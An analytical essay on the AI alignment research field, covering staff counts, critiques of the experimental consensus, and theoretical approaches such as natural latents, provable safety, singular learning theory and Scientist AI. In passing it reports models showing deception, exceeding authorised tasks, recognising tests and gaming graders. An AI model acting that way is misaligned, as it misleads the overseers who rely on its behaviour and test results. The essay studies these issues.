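Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a series of annual surveys of the field, calls the largest branch of experimental work "iterative alignment", in which developers adjust a model's outputs until it behaves as they want. The review lists the assumptions under which this would be enough. It assumes that language models are not very dangerous to begin with, that progress is generally smooth, and that alignment is easier to achieve than the abilities that would make a model dangerous. It also assumes that a model would find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt, and that training it towards what people want also steers it away from what they do not want.

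Probably few researchers believe all of this. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues more cautiously that models have become better aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, but that this improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

Lists of research priorities also lean towards experimental work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international document from July, begins with chapters on assessing risks and building trustworthy systems. In *Expert Survey* (2025), experts scored research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, and the organisers multiplied the two scores to rank them. Forecasting what AI will be able to do ranked first, and six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous abilities. Theoretical work ranked lower.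 But some of the highest scores average only four people's ratings, and multiplying by tractability penalises hard problems. For example, an area with 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10 points, while one with 4 and 3 gets 12. The ranking therefore does not show whether the experts thought theory was unimportant or just difficult.

AI experts outside the field often do not know the arguments for theory. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who split into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves.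 This argument is central to the early theorists' case. Experts who have never heard it cannot have rejected it, so their lack of interest in theory is weak evidence against theory.

The best-known dissenters are Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect little of what works on current models to carry over to much stronger ones. Ngo thinks the field lacks the right concepts. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he writes that almost everyone producing important new ideas about general AI works apart from the network of company safety teams and charities where most of the money and jobs are. His examples include Janus and other writers on personas, MIRI's former agent foundations team, and Jan Kulveit and his collaborators, who are closer to that network than the others.

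AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, published by May 2024, reports that alignment researchers themselves generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, or that its research agendas covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio promotes neglected approaches, so it had an interest in this result. If the result is right, many researchers follow the consensus in their work without believing it is sufficient.

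### How many people work on what

Arb Research's review covered the year to 30 November 2025. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each of about 70 agendas and relied on public information. They estimated staff in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

| Type of work | Estimated full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 |
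| Tests of what models can do | 100 or more |
| Attacks on models to find their faults | 100 or more |
| Filters, monitors and other safeguards around models | 100 or more |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 |
| Emergent misalignment | 10–50 |
| Stories about AI in training data | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts) | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents) | 3 |

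The rows cannot be added together because one person can appear in several. The estimates are rough. A reader from AE Studio found that the review's entry on the company listed three papers under titles that did not exist, and the reviewers have since corrected it. The reviewers also admit that the review mostly captures work on problems that somebody can already write a paper about, so it probably misses some early theory.

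In a second count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) used staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to make what it called an intuitive guess for each organisation. It estimated 604 full-time technical staff at 67 active organisations, and about 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its estimates for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff.

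By category, his table adds up to 122 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 82 in the safety of language models and 190 in a miscellaneous group that he describes as mostly experimental. Agent foundations has 8. The Alignment Research Center, which also works on theory, has 4 more, so together they make up 2% of the total. The table lists 10 people for MIRI's closed team, so one organisation's decision in 2024 cut the number in agent foundations from 18 to 8.

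The two counts measure different things. One lists 15 people at OpenAI, while the other lists more than 500 working on iterative alignment alone, because it includes the company teams that turn a raw language model into a product. Commenters on the organisation count thought it was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 rather than 30, and another calculated from past corrections that the total might need to rise by 50–100%. A count of organisations also misses theorists who work alone, including any former MIRI staff who continued their research. Still, both sources suggest that at most several dozen people work on mathematical theory, compared with many hundreds who experiment on current models.

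Funding data are much worse. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder. The article does not break the sum down by type of research, and Arb Research does not collect funding totals, although it notes that Coefficient gave more than $1 million for work on emergent misalignment. AI companies pay for iterative alignment themselves, so grants are a poor guide to total funding. Arb estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large companies.

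By both counts, the field is growing about 20% a year, and a much larger influx may be coming. By one forecast, AI safety research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Their choice of research topics could soon influence the field more than the founders' beliefs do.

### Wentworth on easy problems

Wentworth's story of Alice, who leaves a hard problem, and Bob, who stays with an easy one, explains how newcomers end up on tractable work. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he applies the same idea to companies. He imagines a chief executive, Sam, who wants to win the race to general AI and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults two respected thinkers. Eliezer's view implies that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while Paul's can, with some effort, be read as allowing a race. Sam makes a simplified version of Paul's view the company's official position. Sam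 may be entirely sincere, but the company supports the more convenient theory whether or not it is true.

Wentworth thinks newcomers also avoid hard problems by reflex. His example is Carol, who is working out how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. She notices that an AI able to tamper with its sensors could make some problems undetectable, so nobody would get the feedback that trial and error requires. She briefly wonders whether anyone could do without that feedback, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to an easier problem. She finds a reason only afterwards, for example that the easier problem will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder one.

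Wentworth blames recruitment for this. Many newcomers arrive through student clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He thinks most of them lack the technical skill to see how to approach the hard problems, which he says requires roughly the level of a postdoctoral physicist. He would recruit people at that level and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

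The selection part of this explanation is plausible because it assumes only that funders find it easier to see that a project is producing something than to judge whether it matters. But that bias need not favour experiments, since a theorem is also a visible result. MIRI's work on logical induction, for example, helped it win its $3.75 million grant in 2017.

The account of Carol is much harder to test, since any reason she gives for her choice counts as a rationalisation. Wentworth acknowledges that he is speculating about other people's thinking and that they will find it unfair. MIRI's history is also evidence against his remedy. The institute gave mathematically able people years to work on the hard problems, fairly separately from mainstream machine learning, but closed its theory team in 2024. Progress on these problems may still require very able people in a separate community, but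 having them was not enough at MIRI.

### Ngo on machine learning and the AI companies

Ngo thinks that one way alignment researchers gave up their independence was through the language they used. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he writes that he, Open Philanthropy and other groups pushed hard for ideas that machine-learning researchers would recognise. One result was OpenAI's research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever took up after becoming worried about alignment. Ngo considered the project unpromising from the start because it stayed within the concepts of machine learning. Another participant in the discussion recalled that this framing was chosen to let machine-learning researchers contribute, and agreed that it had not worked out.

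Ngo is less sure about another case. Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI, coined the term "out-of-context reasoning" for the ability that let a model answer as the chatbot Pangolin after only reading about it. Ngo grants that putting this idea in machine-learning terms seems to have helped Evans and others run interesting experiments. So this kind of translation does not always spoil an idea, and it may work best when the idea describes something a model can already do.

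Ngo's second charge, in *What just happened?*, is that alignment research came to serve the AI companies. He argues that around the time of OpenAI's founding, researchers began to justify projects by their expected consequences, and that people can nearly always imagine consequences that favour the project they already want to do. OpenAI's safety researchers applied RLHF to language models, and the company's evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger trained only on examples. Another project gave a model access to the web, partly in the hope that looking things up would make it more honest. ChatGPT grew out of both projects, and its success brought many billions of dollars into AI development. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF. Ngo finds this hard to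 believe, given the evaluators' preference and the erratic behaviour of an early Bing chatbot trained without RLHF.

Ngo is especially critical of arguments about "overhangs". An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computer chips, that developers might suddenly exploit, causing a dangerous jump in AI ability. Some safety researchers concluded that using up these resources early was better because later progress would then be slower. Each assumed that something else would still limit the pace. But if one group speeds up work on algorithms for this reason, another increases investment and a third expands the supply of researchers, little remains to slow progress.

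He adds that people in the field, himself included, hardly ever criticised the companies in public. He recently discovered that years ago he had strongly downvoted a post by Adam Shimi on this subject, and thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI.

Wei Dai, who has criticised plans for building safe AI since the early days of LessWrong, replied that the early theorists had planned badly too. For years MIRI meant to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that plan. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. Dai pointed to MIRI's statement of it around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and what a former MIRI researcher had told him about an attempt to recruit people for a serious push.

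Ngo also answered that MIRI's plan would do little harm if it failed. Its first step was to solve the theory, and a team that never completes this step never builds anything dangerous. That is an advantage over a plan that starts by training larger models, but it doesn't make MIRI's strategy more likely to succeed. Dai's examples also still count against the idea that the field reasoned well until the companies corrupted it.

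Another participant's simpler explanation was that making AI more capable was much easier than aligning it. If so, people who set out to do both would have ended up working mostly on capabilities, even without pressure to conform. Defenders of the consensus can similarly argue that researchers tried both theory and experiment, and moved to experiment because it produced results.

The timing fits this defence and Ngo's account equally well. The number of technical staff grew slowly until 2020 and then quickly, just as language models became worth experimenting on, but the companies' budgets grew in the same years. How researchers respond when a well-funded method disappoints them is more informative. Google DeepMind's team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after a simple probe outperformed them, which suggests that researchers do respond to results. But the team switched from one experimental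 method to another, and Ngo's complaint is that almost nobody makes a bigger change than that.

### Shared funders, friends and venues

Researchers who know one another well can also come to agree for social reasons. Transformer describes a field in which funders, company staff and non-profit researchers live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, and many are friends or partners. The same few donors pay for much of the research and for the programmes that train newcomers. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, is typical. Its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient and other organisations connected with effective altruism.

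Some critics think these ties have affected what people study. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of one kind of interpretability research to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to the subject stay away from academic conferences and rediscover existing methods. David Krueger, an AI professor, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish papers in the usual places. They typically told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

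Researchers outside the consensus also tend to favour people they know. Alex Altair, who runs a small agent foundations group, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Shared funders do not always produce uniformity. Open Philanthropy paid for much of MIRI's work although most of its advisers were sceptical. A field with one dominant funder depends heavily on that funder's taste, and the funder may support a minority approach or leave it without money.

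The usual defence of insularity is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also often poor. But researchers who skip it need some other way for outsiders to catch mistakes, and a little evidence suggests they lack one. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also classified all the papers himself and is proposing a code of practice that would require these checks. He did find that nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations properly.

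### When concentration harms a field

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked in 1990 how a scientific community should divide its labour when one method looks better than another. If every scientist picks the method most likely to succeed, they all pick the same one. The community may do better if some work on the less promising method, because an extra person adds little to a crowded project.

Suppose that *n* people working on method A succeed with probability 0.8(1 − e^(−n/10)), and that *n* people working on method B succeed with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−n/10)). Each probability rises quickly at first and then levels off, at 80% for A and 30% for B. Suppose also that the two methods succeed or fail independently.

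- With 100 people on A, the chance of success is 80%. If 30 of them move to B, the chance for A is still almost 80%, and B has a chance of about 29%. Both fail with probability 0.20 × 0.71, or about 14%, so the chance of at least one success is about 86%.
- With 10 people on A, the chance is about 51%. If 3 of them move to B, A's chance falls to 40% and B's is only 8%. The chance of at least one success drops to about 45%.

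Everyone should work on A until the field reaches about two dozen people. Beyond that size, the best division gives A about 22 more people than B, however large the field becomes. The first few people to move to B make the most difference. If 100 people all work on A, moving 10 of them to B raises the chance of success from 80% to 84%.

This calculation assumes that people know which method is better. If all 10 choose B by mistake, their chance is 19% rather than 51%. If they have no idea which is better and toss a coin to pick one method for everybody, their chance averages 35%, whereas an even split gives them 40%. So although the early field was far too small to try everything, the first theorists were right to concentrate only if they had good reason to be confident in theory. Their arguments for understanding an AI before building it were serious, but they had very little evidence that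 the particular mathematics they chose would provide that understanding.

Today's field is well past the threshold. On these numbers, having 12 theorists among 604 researchers would be a mistake even if theory were much less promising than experiments, because moving another 20 or 30 people to theory would barely set back the experiments. But this conclusion depends on how hard alignment is. If each method needs hundreds of people before it makes much progress, so that the 10 in both formulas should be 300, the threshold rises to about 670 people and the present field is too small to divide. Splitting also helps less if both methods would fail for the same reason, such as a lack of time, or if researchers can't easily switch methods. Someone who is good at training networks may have little to offer a mathematical theory.

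Kitcher thought that ambition could solve part of the problem. If 100 people working on A share the credit for a success equally, each can expect 0.8% of a prize. The first person to try B alone has a nearly 3% chance of winning the whole prize, and so has a selfish reason to switch. This incentive is weak in alignment, where a researcher usually needs a salary and some publishable results long before anyone could win one. That is why Bob in Wentworth's story stays where he is.

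Communication among researchers can matter as well as their numbers. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks best, shares the results with some or all of the others, and updates their beliefs about the new method. Zollman found that groups in which each scientist heard from only a few others settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone heard everything, although they took longer. A run of bad luck can make the better method look worse. For example, a method that works 55% of the time has about a 26% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten trials. If everyone sees those trials, everyone may drop the method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

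Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed that this advantage of limited communication appears only when there are few scientists, each gathers little data, and the two methods are nearly equal. Otherwise, free communication works about as well and is faster. The alignment field of 2010 may have met these conditions, since it was small and had hardly any data. Today's experimenters are more numerous and can gather data quickly, so Zollman's result is a poor reason for them to talk to one another less. It applies better to the few remaining theorists. If many people did take MIRI's retreat as proof that every similar approach would fail, they behaved like scientists in Zollman's simulation who all drop a method after seeing the same bad results.

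### What happens when a leading scientist dies

In 2019, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin published evidence on how leaders shape a field. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared their subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more there on average, and within about five years they had made up for the collaborators' decline. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

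Few of the dead scientists had controlled grants or journals, so they had not simply kept rivals out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. Fewer outsiders entered when a dead scientist's close collaborators influenced funding or journals, and when the subfield's researchers were tightly connected.

Alignment research has both of those features, which suggests that a change of leadership would open it to outsiders less than it would an average subfield in biology. The comparison is loose, because biology has thousands of trained people in neighbouring subjects who can move in and public agencies willing to fund them. Alignment has had nothing quite like the death of a leader, but MIRI's withdrawal from theory came close. The counts so far don't show outsiders rushing to take MIRI's place.

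### Does the consensus correct itself?

Experiments can lead a company to change its plans. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, whose reporting Reuters relayed, described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. This is hard to reconcile with the view that company safety work only justifies what the company already wants to do.

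However, OpenAI corrected a decision about one product, which is easier than correcting a decision about which research to do. Experimenters have corrected some research decisions too, for instance when they cut back on sparse autoencoders and when they returned to single neurons. In each case, they could test an existing model and get a disappointing or surprising result. No such test yet exists for the assumption that today's methods will work on far more capable systems, so researchers who share that assumption have no comparable way to find out if it is wrong.

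The tests may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model released in November, describes more signs that the model recognised when it was in a test (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). When a new model passes tests that an earlier one failed, the score alone doesn't show whether its developers made it better aligned or better at recognising tests.

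## Approaches outside the consensus and the evidence for each

In 2022 Soares reviewed more than a dozen plans for making advanced AI safe and concluded that most of them missed the hard part. He sees the hard part as the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities outrun its alignment. He expects this because an AI may gain much of its ability from something other than training. People developed most of their technology by learning from one another and writing things down, without much change in their genes. If an AI improves in a similar way, developers' corrections during training will not affect what it learns later. He counted about four approaches that addressed the problem directly, three of them supported by MIRI. At least nine others either assumed the problem would not arise or tried to avoid it.

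One of the plans Soares criticised was to train AI to be truthful, so that people could ask it whether it was plotting against them. He argued that nobody knows how to keep a powerful AI directed at any chosen goal, and that "truth" is harder to specify than "diamond". A co-author of the proposal replied that the group had never meant it to solve the hard part, but that truthful AI might leave society better prepared, and the work might attract talented people who would not otherwise think about alignment. The co-author could not see the hard part clearly, and feared that working on it too early would miss the point.

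Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier worked on the theory of shutdown buttons, defended experiments more directly. His group's benchmark trains an image classifier on faces whose expression always matches a word written on the picture, then tests it on smiling faces with the word "SAD" on them. The classifier should detect that its training fits two rules, one based on the expression and one on the word, and request clarification from people about which they meant. Armstrong said that after many years he thought philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could for now, and that new theory would come out of practical experiments. Soares thought the method was worth using but shallow, because asking about unclear cases helps only if designers can already make an AI care about the answer.

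Nobody can yet test the prediction behind Soares's complaint, but it gives a reason to ask whether any given plan would keep working if an AI came to think in ways its designers had never seen.

### Concepts that different minds must share

Soares made an exception for Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, which he thought aimed at the real problem. Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, whatever kind of mind is studying it. If so, people could find familiar concepts even inside a very alien AI. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, one mind can be sure of finding its own concepts in another.

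A latent is something a mind uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, as a doctor explains a fever and a rash by an infection. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latents. Each latent must account for the whole connection between the observations. Alice's latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

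- Mediation: once she knows the latent, one observation tells her nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: she can work out the latent from either observation alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. Once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn nothing more about the molecules in one part of the gas from those in a distant part, and she can work out the temperature from any large enough part. The bias of a loaded die meets only the first condition if each observation is a single roll, because she cannot work out the bias from one roll.

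According to the theorem, Alice can be certain of working out her latent from Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. To see why a natural latent is enough, let hers be the colour of a bicycle, which shows in each of two small patches of a photograph. Suppose Bob's latent didn't determine the colour, and left red and blue equally likely. His latent has to satisfy mediation, so the two patches would vary independently once he knew it, and half the time one would be red and the other blue. But the patches always match, so his latent must determine the colour.

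In the other half of the proof, Bob uses the first patch as his latent. This satisfies mediation, since someone who already knows the first patch learns nothing more about it from the second. Alice wants a guarantee that covers this case, so she must be able to work out her latent from the first patch alone. Bob could equally have used the second patch, so she must be able to work it out from that patch alone too. Her latent must therefore also meet the redundancy condition.

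Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version. For example, suppose Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. Her two answers differ only about 2% of the time. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias can nearly always predict her answer.

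The theorem shows that a translation exists but gives no method for finding it inside a neural network. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent at all, and nobody has shown that concepts such as manipulation or consent have one. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to divide up what they see in the same way and to expect the same things, whereas a superintelligence would predict many things better than people do. A reader of Soares's post worried that minds may be able to store the same concept in many equally natural formats. Soares doubts the main hypothesis, and adds that identifying an AI's concepts would only be a first step, because designers would still have to make the AI pursue the right one.

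The theory matters most if experimenters are wrong to expect that they can always learn what a network represents by inspecting it. If an AI's concepts developed beyond those its probes were built to detect, a theory of which concepts must remain after the change would be valuable.

### Whether minds obey simple laws

Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, thinks this kind of mathematics could help align neural networks that engineers built without it. For example, researchers might search a trained network for a natural latent, a variable that meets the two conditions, check that it matches a human concept, and use it to monitor or steer the network.

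One reader replied to Ngo that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, that any such theory would therefore need wildly unrealistic assumptions, and that studying human intelligence more closely would be a better use of time. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and about life before Darwin. His examples are all fields where somebody did find a simple law, so they show that apparent messiness proves little, but not how often a field that looks messy turns out to have a simple law. He accepts that some fields have stayed messy.

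An early contributor to agent foundations was less hopeful than Ngo and called the field an extremely fun branch of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AIs companies are now developing. Soares was sympathetic to the work but guessed that, at the previous decade's pace, it would take about a century to yield enough understanding to align an AI. He thought fifty people might do better than the handful then trying. Wentworth and Lorell's result modestly supports Ngo's view because it is short and exact, and it applies to any mind that models the world with probabilities. However, it is about what minds know, and the founders thought the harder problem was what an AI would want.

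### Proofs of safety for whole systems

Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want developers to prove that a system is safe before they use it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components: a mathematical model of the world in which the AI will act, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification in that model, or that its probability of failing to do so is very small.

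The most impressive proofs so far are about ordinary software. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude, in a project with Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. For some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Such work used to be extremely slow, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

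One of the new results shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Every term in that statement has an exact meaning inside a computer, unlike "harm". For example, a programmer can prove that an insulin pump's software never releases more than a fixed dose per hour. To prove that the patient will be safe, the programmer would also need a correct model of the patient's body, meals and exercise, and of what happens if the sensor slips.

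A proof about the world is therefore only as good as the model behind it. If a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, the overall risk could be as high as about 1%. A better proof would hardly reduce it. Soares makes a similar point in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Newton's mechanics passed a thousand tests, yet anyone who used it to aim a probe travelling near the speed of light would miss.

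Neural networks add another difficulty because they are much harder to reason about than human-written programs. Jason Gross and colleagues showed in 2024 that researchers who understand how a small network works can prove a minimum for its accuracy, but their networks only picked the largest of a few numbers. Proofs about idealised agents reach much stronger conclusions. One commenter on Soares's post had designed an agent that provably won't try to kill everyone if a setting is high enough, while still eventually matching human intelligence. The commenter conceded that the design is far too slow to run and may need an enormously long training period. The design also assumes that one of the theories the agent considers is exactly true.

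Resolution, a non-profit launched in 2026 by people from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group, has a more limited aim. It wants to prove that, under certain assumptions about training, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training time and data increase. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to prove them for networks. It hopes instead to bring real training as close as possible to the conditions the theorems assume.

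Proofs matter if the consensus is wrong that testing gives enough assurance. A system that fails 3 times in 10,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 10,000 representative tests. With a million uses a day, it would fail about 300 times a day, which is acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for disasters. Tests may also be unrepresentative, especially if the system can recognise them.

### Why training settles on one solution

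Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that many rules can fit the same training examples, so the learning method determines which one a machine adopts. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is an attempt to predict which rule that will be.

The theory depends on how precisely training must set the weights to reach a given solution. In a network with a single weight *w*, whose best value is 0, an error of *w*² stays below 0.0001 only if the weight is within 0.01 of zero. If the error is *w*⁴, the weight can be up to 0.1 away, a range ten times as wide. The learning coefficient, λ, is lower when the weights need less precision. It is ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second.

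After *n* examples, each solution gets a score of roughly

*nL* + λ ln *n*

where *L* is its average error per example. Lower scores win, and a solution whose score is lower by *d* is e*ᵈ* times as likely. Suppose a crude shortcut has *L* = 0.02 and λ = 10, while a more accurate but fussier rule has *L* = 0.01 and λ = 30. After 19,000 examples, the odds favour the shortcut by more than 1,000 to 1. After 21,000, they favour the accurate rule by more than 50,000 to 1. So a small amount of extra data can abruptly change what a network has learned.

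This could matter a great deal for alignment. If an honest solution and one that games the grader have the same error, λ determines which one training produces, and tests on the training tasks would not reveal which one it had produced. Developers who could estimate λ during training might predict a shift from one to the other and alter the data before it happens.

Researchers have partly tested the idea on real networks. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated λ throughout the training of small transformers. Training fell into distinct stages, most of which matched changes in what the network did, such as beginning to continue patterns from earlier in a text. Resolution's founders, who include several people from Timaeus, say the research now has practical applications to models with billions of weights.

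The most serious objection is that Watanabe's theory describes an idealised learner that considers all possible settings of the weights at once. Actual training moves one network along one path, and may never reach the solution with the best score. The theory also cannot determine which behaviour to aim for. Resolution's founders concede that it might identify what to adjust during training, but not which settings to choose.

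In his 2023 essay, Soares raised a different objection to any science of how AI works. He expects understanding to make AI more powerful before it makes AI safe, because someone who can see what is wrong with a network's reasoning can also see how to improve it. A critic replied that the Wright brothers spent years making gliders fly better and solved the problem of control only once they had a glider good enough to test, contrary to the claim sometimes made that they solved steering before they worked on power. This is a good argument for learning from working systems, but it is less reassuring about AI, because a failed AI could harm far more people than a bad glider, which could kill only its pilot.

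Singular learning theory matters if developers cannot learn enough about a network by testing it after training. Researchers in the experimental consensus accept that training shapes what a network learns, but most of their methods correct bad behaviour after someone has seen it.

### AI that explains the world without pursuing goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes avoiding the problem of goals by building AI that has none. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this design "Scientist AI". One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. The system would treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming that the sentence is true. It would also consider every plausible theory and report its uncertainty.

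People could use such a system to supervise AIs that do act. Suppose an agent proposes an action, and the Scientist AI has two theories about it. One theory, with a probability of 90%, gives a 0.1% chance of serious harm. The other, with a probability of 10%, gives a 20% chance. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If the limit is 1%, the system blocks the action, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory would allow it.

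The best result so far is mathematical. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied a more cautious system, which estimates risk using whichever of its plausible theories predicts the most danger. They proved that this estimate is very likely to be at least as high as the true risk, provided that the true theory is among its candidate theories. Nobody has built a Scientist AI that could supervise today's best agents.

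Yudkowsky's old reply to Karnofsky's "tool AI" applies here too, since a system that can work out complicated plans may already be directed at goals. Someone could also easily turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. In 2022, Soares objected to Eric Drexler's related plan to divide AI into separate services with no long-term goals. Soares expected the services to be either too weak to matter or capable enough to bring back the whole alignment problem.

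One recent experiment makes Bengio's idea look more plausible than it did in 2012. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the OpenAI model acted more to please its grader after more reinforcement learning. This suggests that at least some goal-seeking comes from a kind of training that designers could leave out. But companies use reinforcement learning because it makes agents more useful. Bengio's idea matters only if these companies are wrong to assume that powerful AI has to be an agent, or if other people can make them use a supervisor that is not an agent.

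### Rules for living together

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind think much of the field aims to find the correct values and put them into an AI, and they reject that aim. They compare researchers who hold it to astronomers, who expect all competent observers to eventually agree about the same sky. People have never agreed about values in this way, but large societies work anyway because their members follow local rules about what is appropriate and put pressure on those who break them. Leibo and colleagues would rather improve these arrangements than search for values that everyone must accept.

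Their *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) explains how a mind might learn such rules. A person asks, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this, and completes the pattern from memory. Someone who grew up hearing rock music at home and going to rock concerts with friends concludes "I am the kind of person who likes rock music", and so chooses more of it. The preference comes from experience and can change with it. On this theory, an AI's values would likewise depend on whom it interacts with and how others respond to it. Research on personas also treats behaviour as the completion of a pattern.

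In a 2022 experiment, Raphael Köster, Leibo and others put learning agents in a simulated world where one kind of berry slowly poisoned them. A rule forbade eating it, and agents could punish those who did. Groups with a second, pointless rule against a harmless berry learned to obey and enforce the useful rule faster, probably because they had more practice. Language models also respond to social pressure. In Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest teammate sharply reduced cheating.

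A reader objected that Leibo and colleagues had misdescribed the field, since few alignment researchers are looking for an objective morality and most would be delighted with an AI that reliably didn't kill people. One of the team answered that researchers may still assume a single correct set of values without noticing. The reader's better objection was that an AI too powerful for anyone to punish might feel no inclination to adopt human rules, just as a hunter can watch a herd follow its own social rules without wanting to adopt them, because human nature doesn't include caring about those rules. Yet the reader also thought humanity would be most likely to survive by making a superintelligence think enough like people to follow human norms without calculating the benefits.

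The approach matters if researchers are wrong to treat alignment as a relationship between one AI and its designers. Companies already run large teams of agents, and Vaid's results show that an agent that behaves well alone can behave badly among other agents.

### What AI mathematics changes

All of these approaches except rules for living together depend on mathematics that few people can do, and AI can now do much of it. Resolution's founders gave this as a main reason for starting their organisation. In 2026 an AI refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. The conjecture's field is close to some alignment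 theory, as both concern what a limited judge can check.

Proof also appeals to people who want AI to do alignment research, because a machine can check a formal proof, so people need not trust the AI that wrote it. Resolution's founders also want to test theories by experiment, so that a mistaken idea has to get past two filters. If 10% of an AI's ideas are good, and each filter passes every good idea but also 20% of the bad ones, then about 36% of the ideas that pass one filter are good. That rises to about 74% for ideas that pass both, provided the filters' errors are independent.

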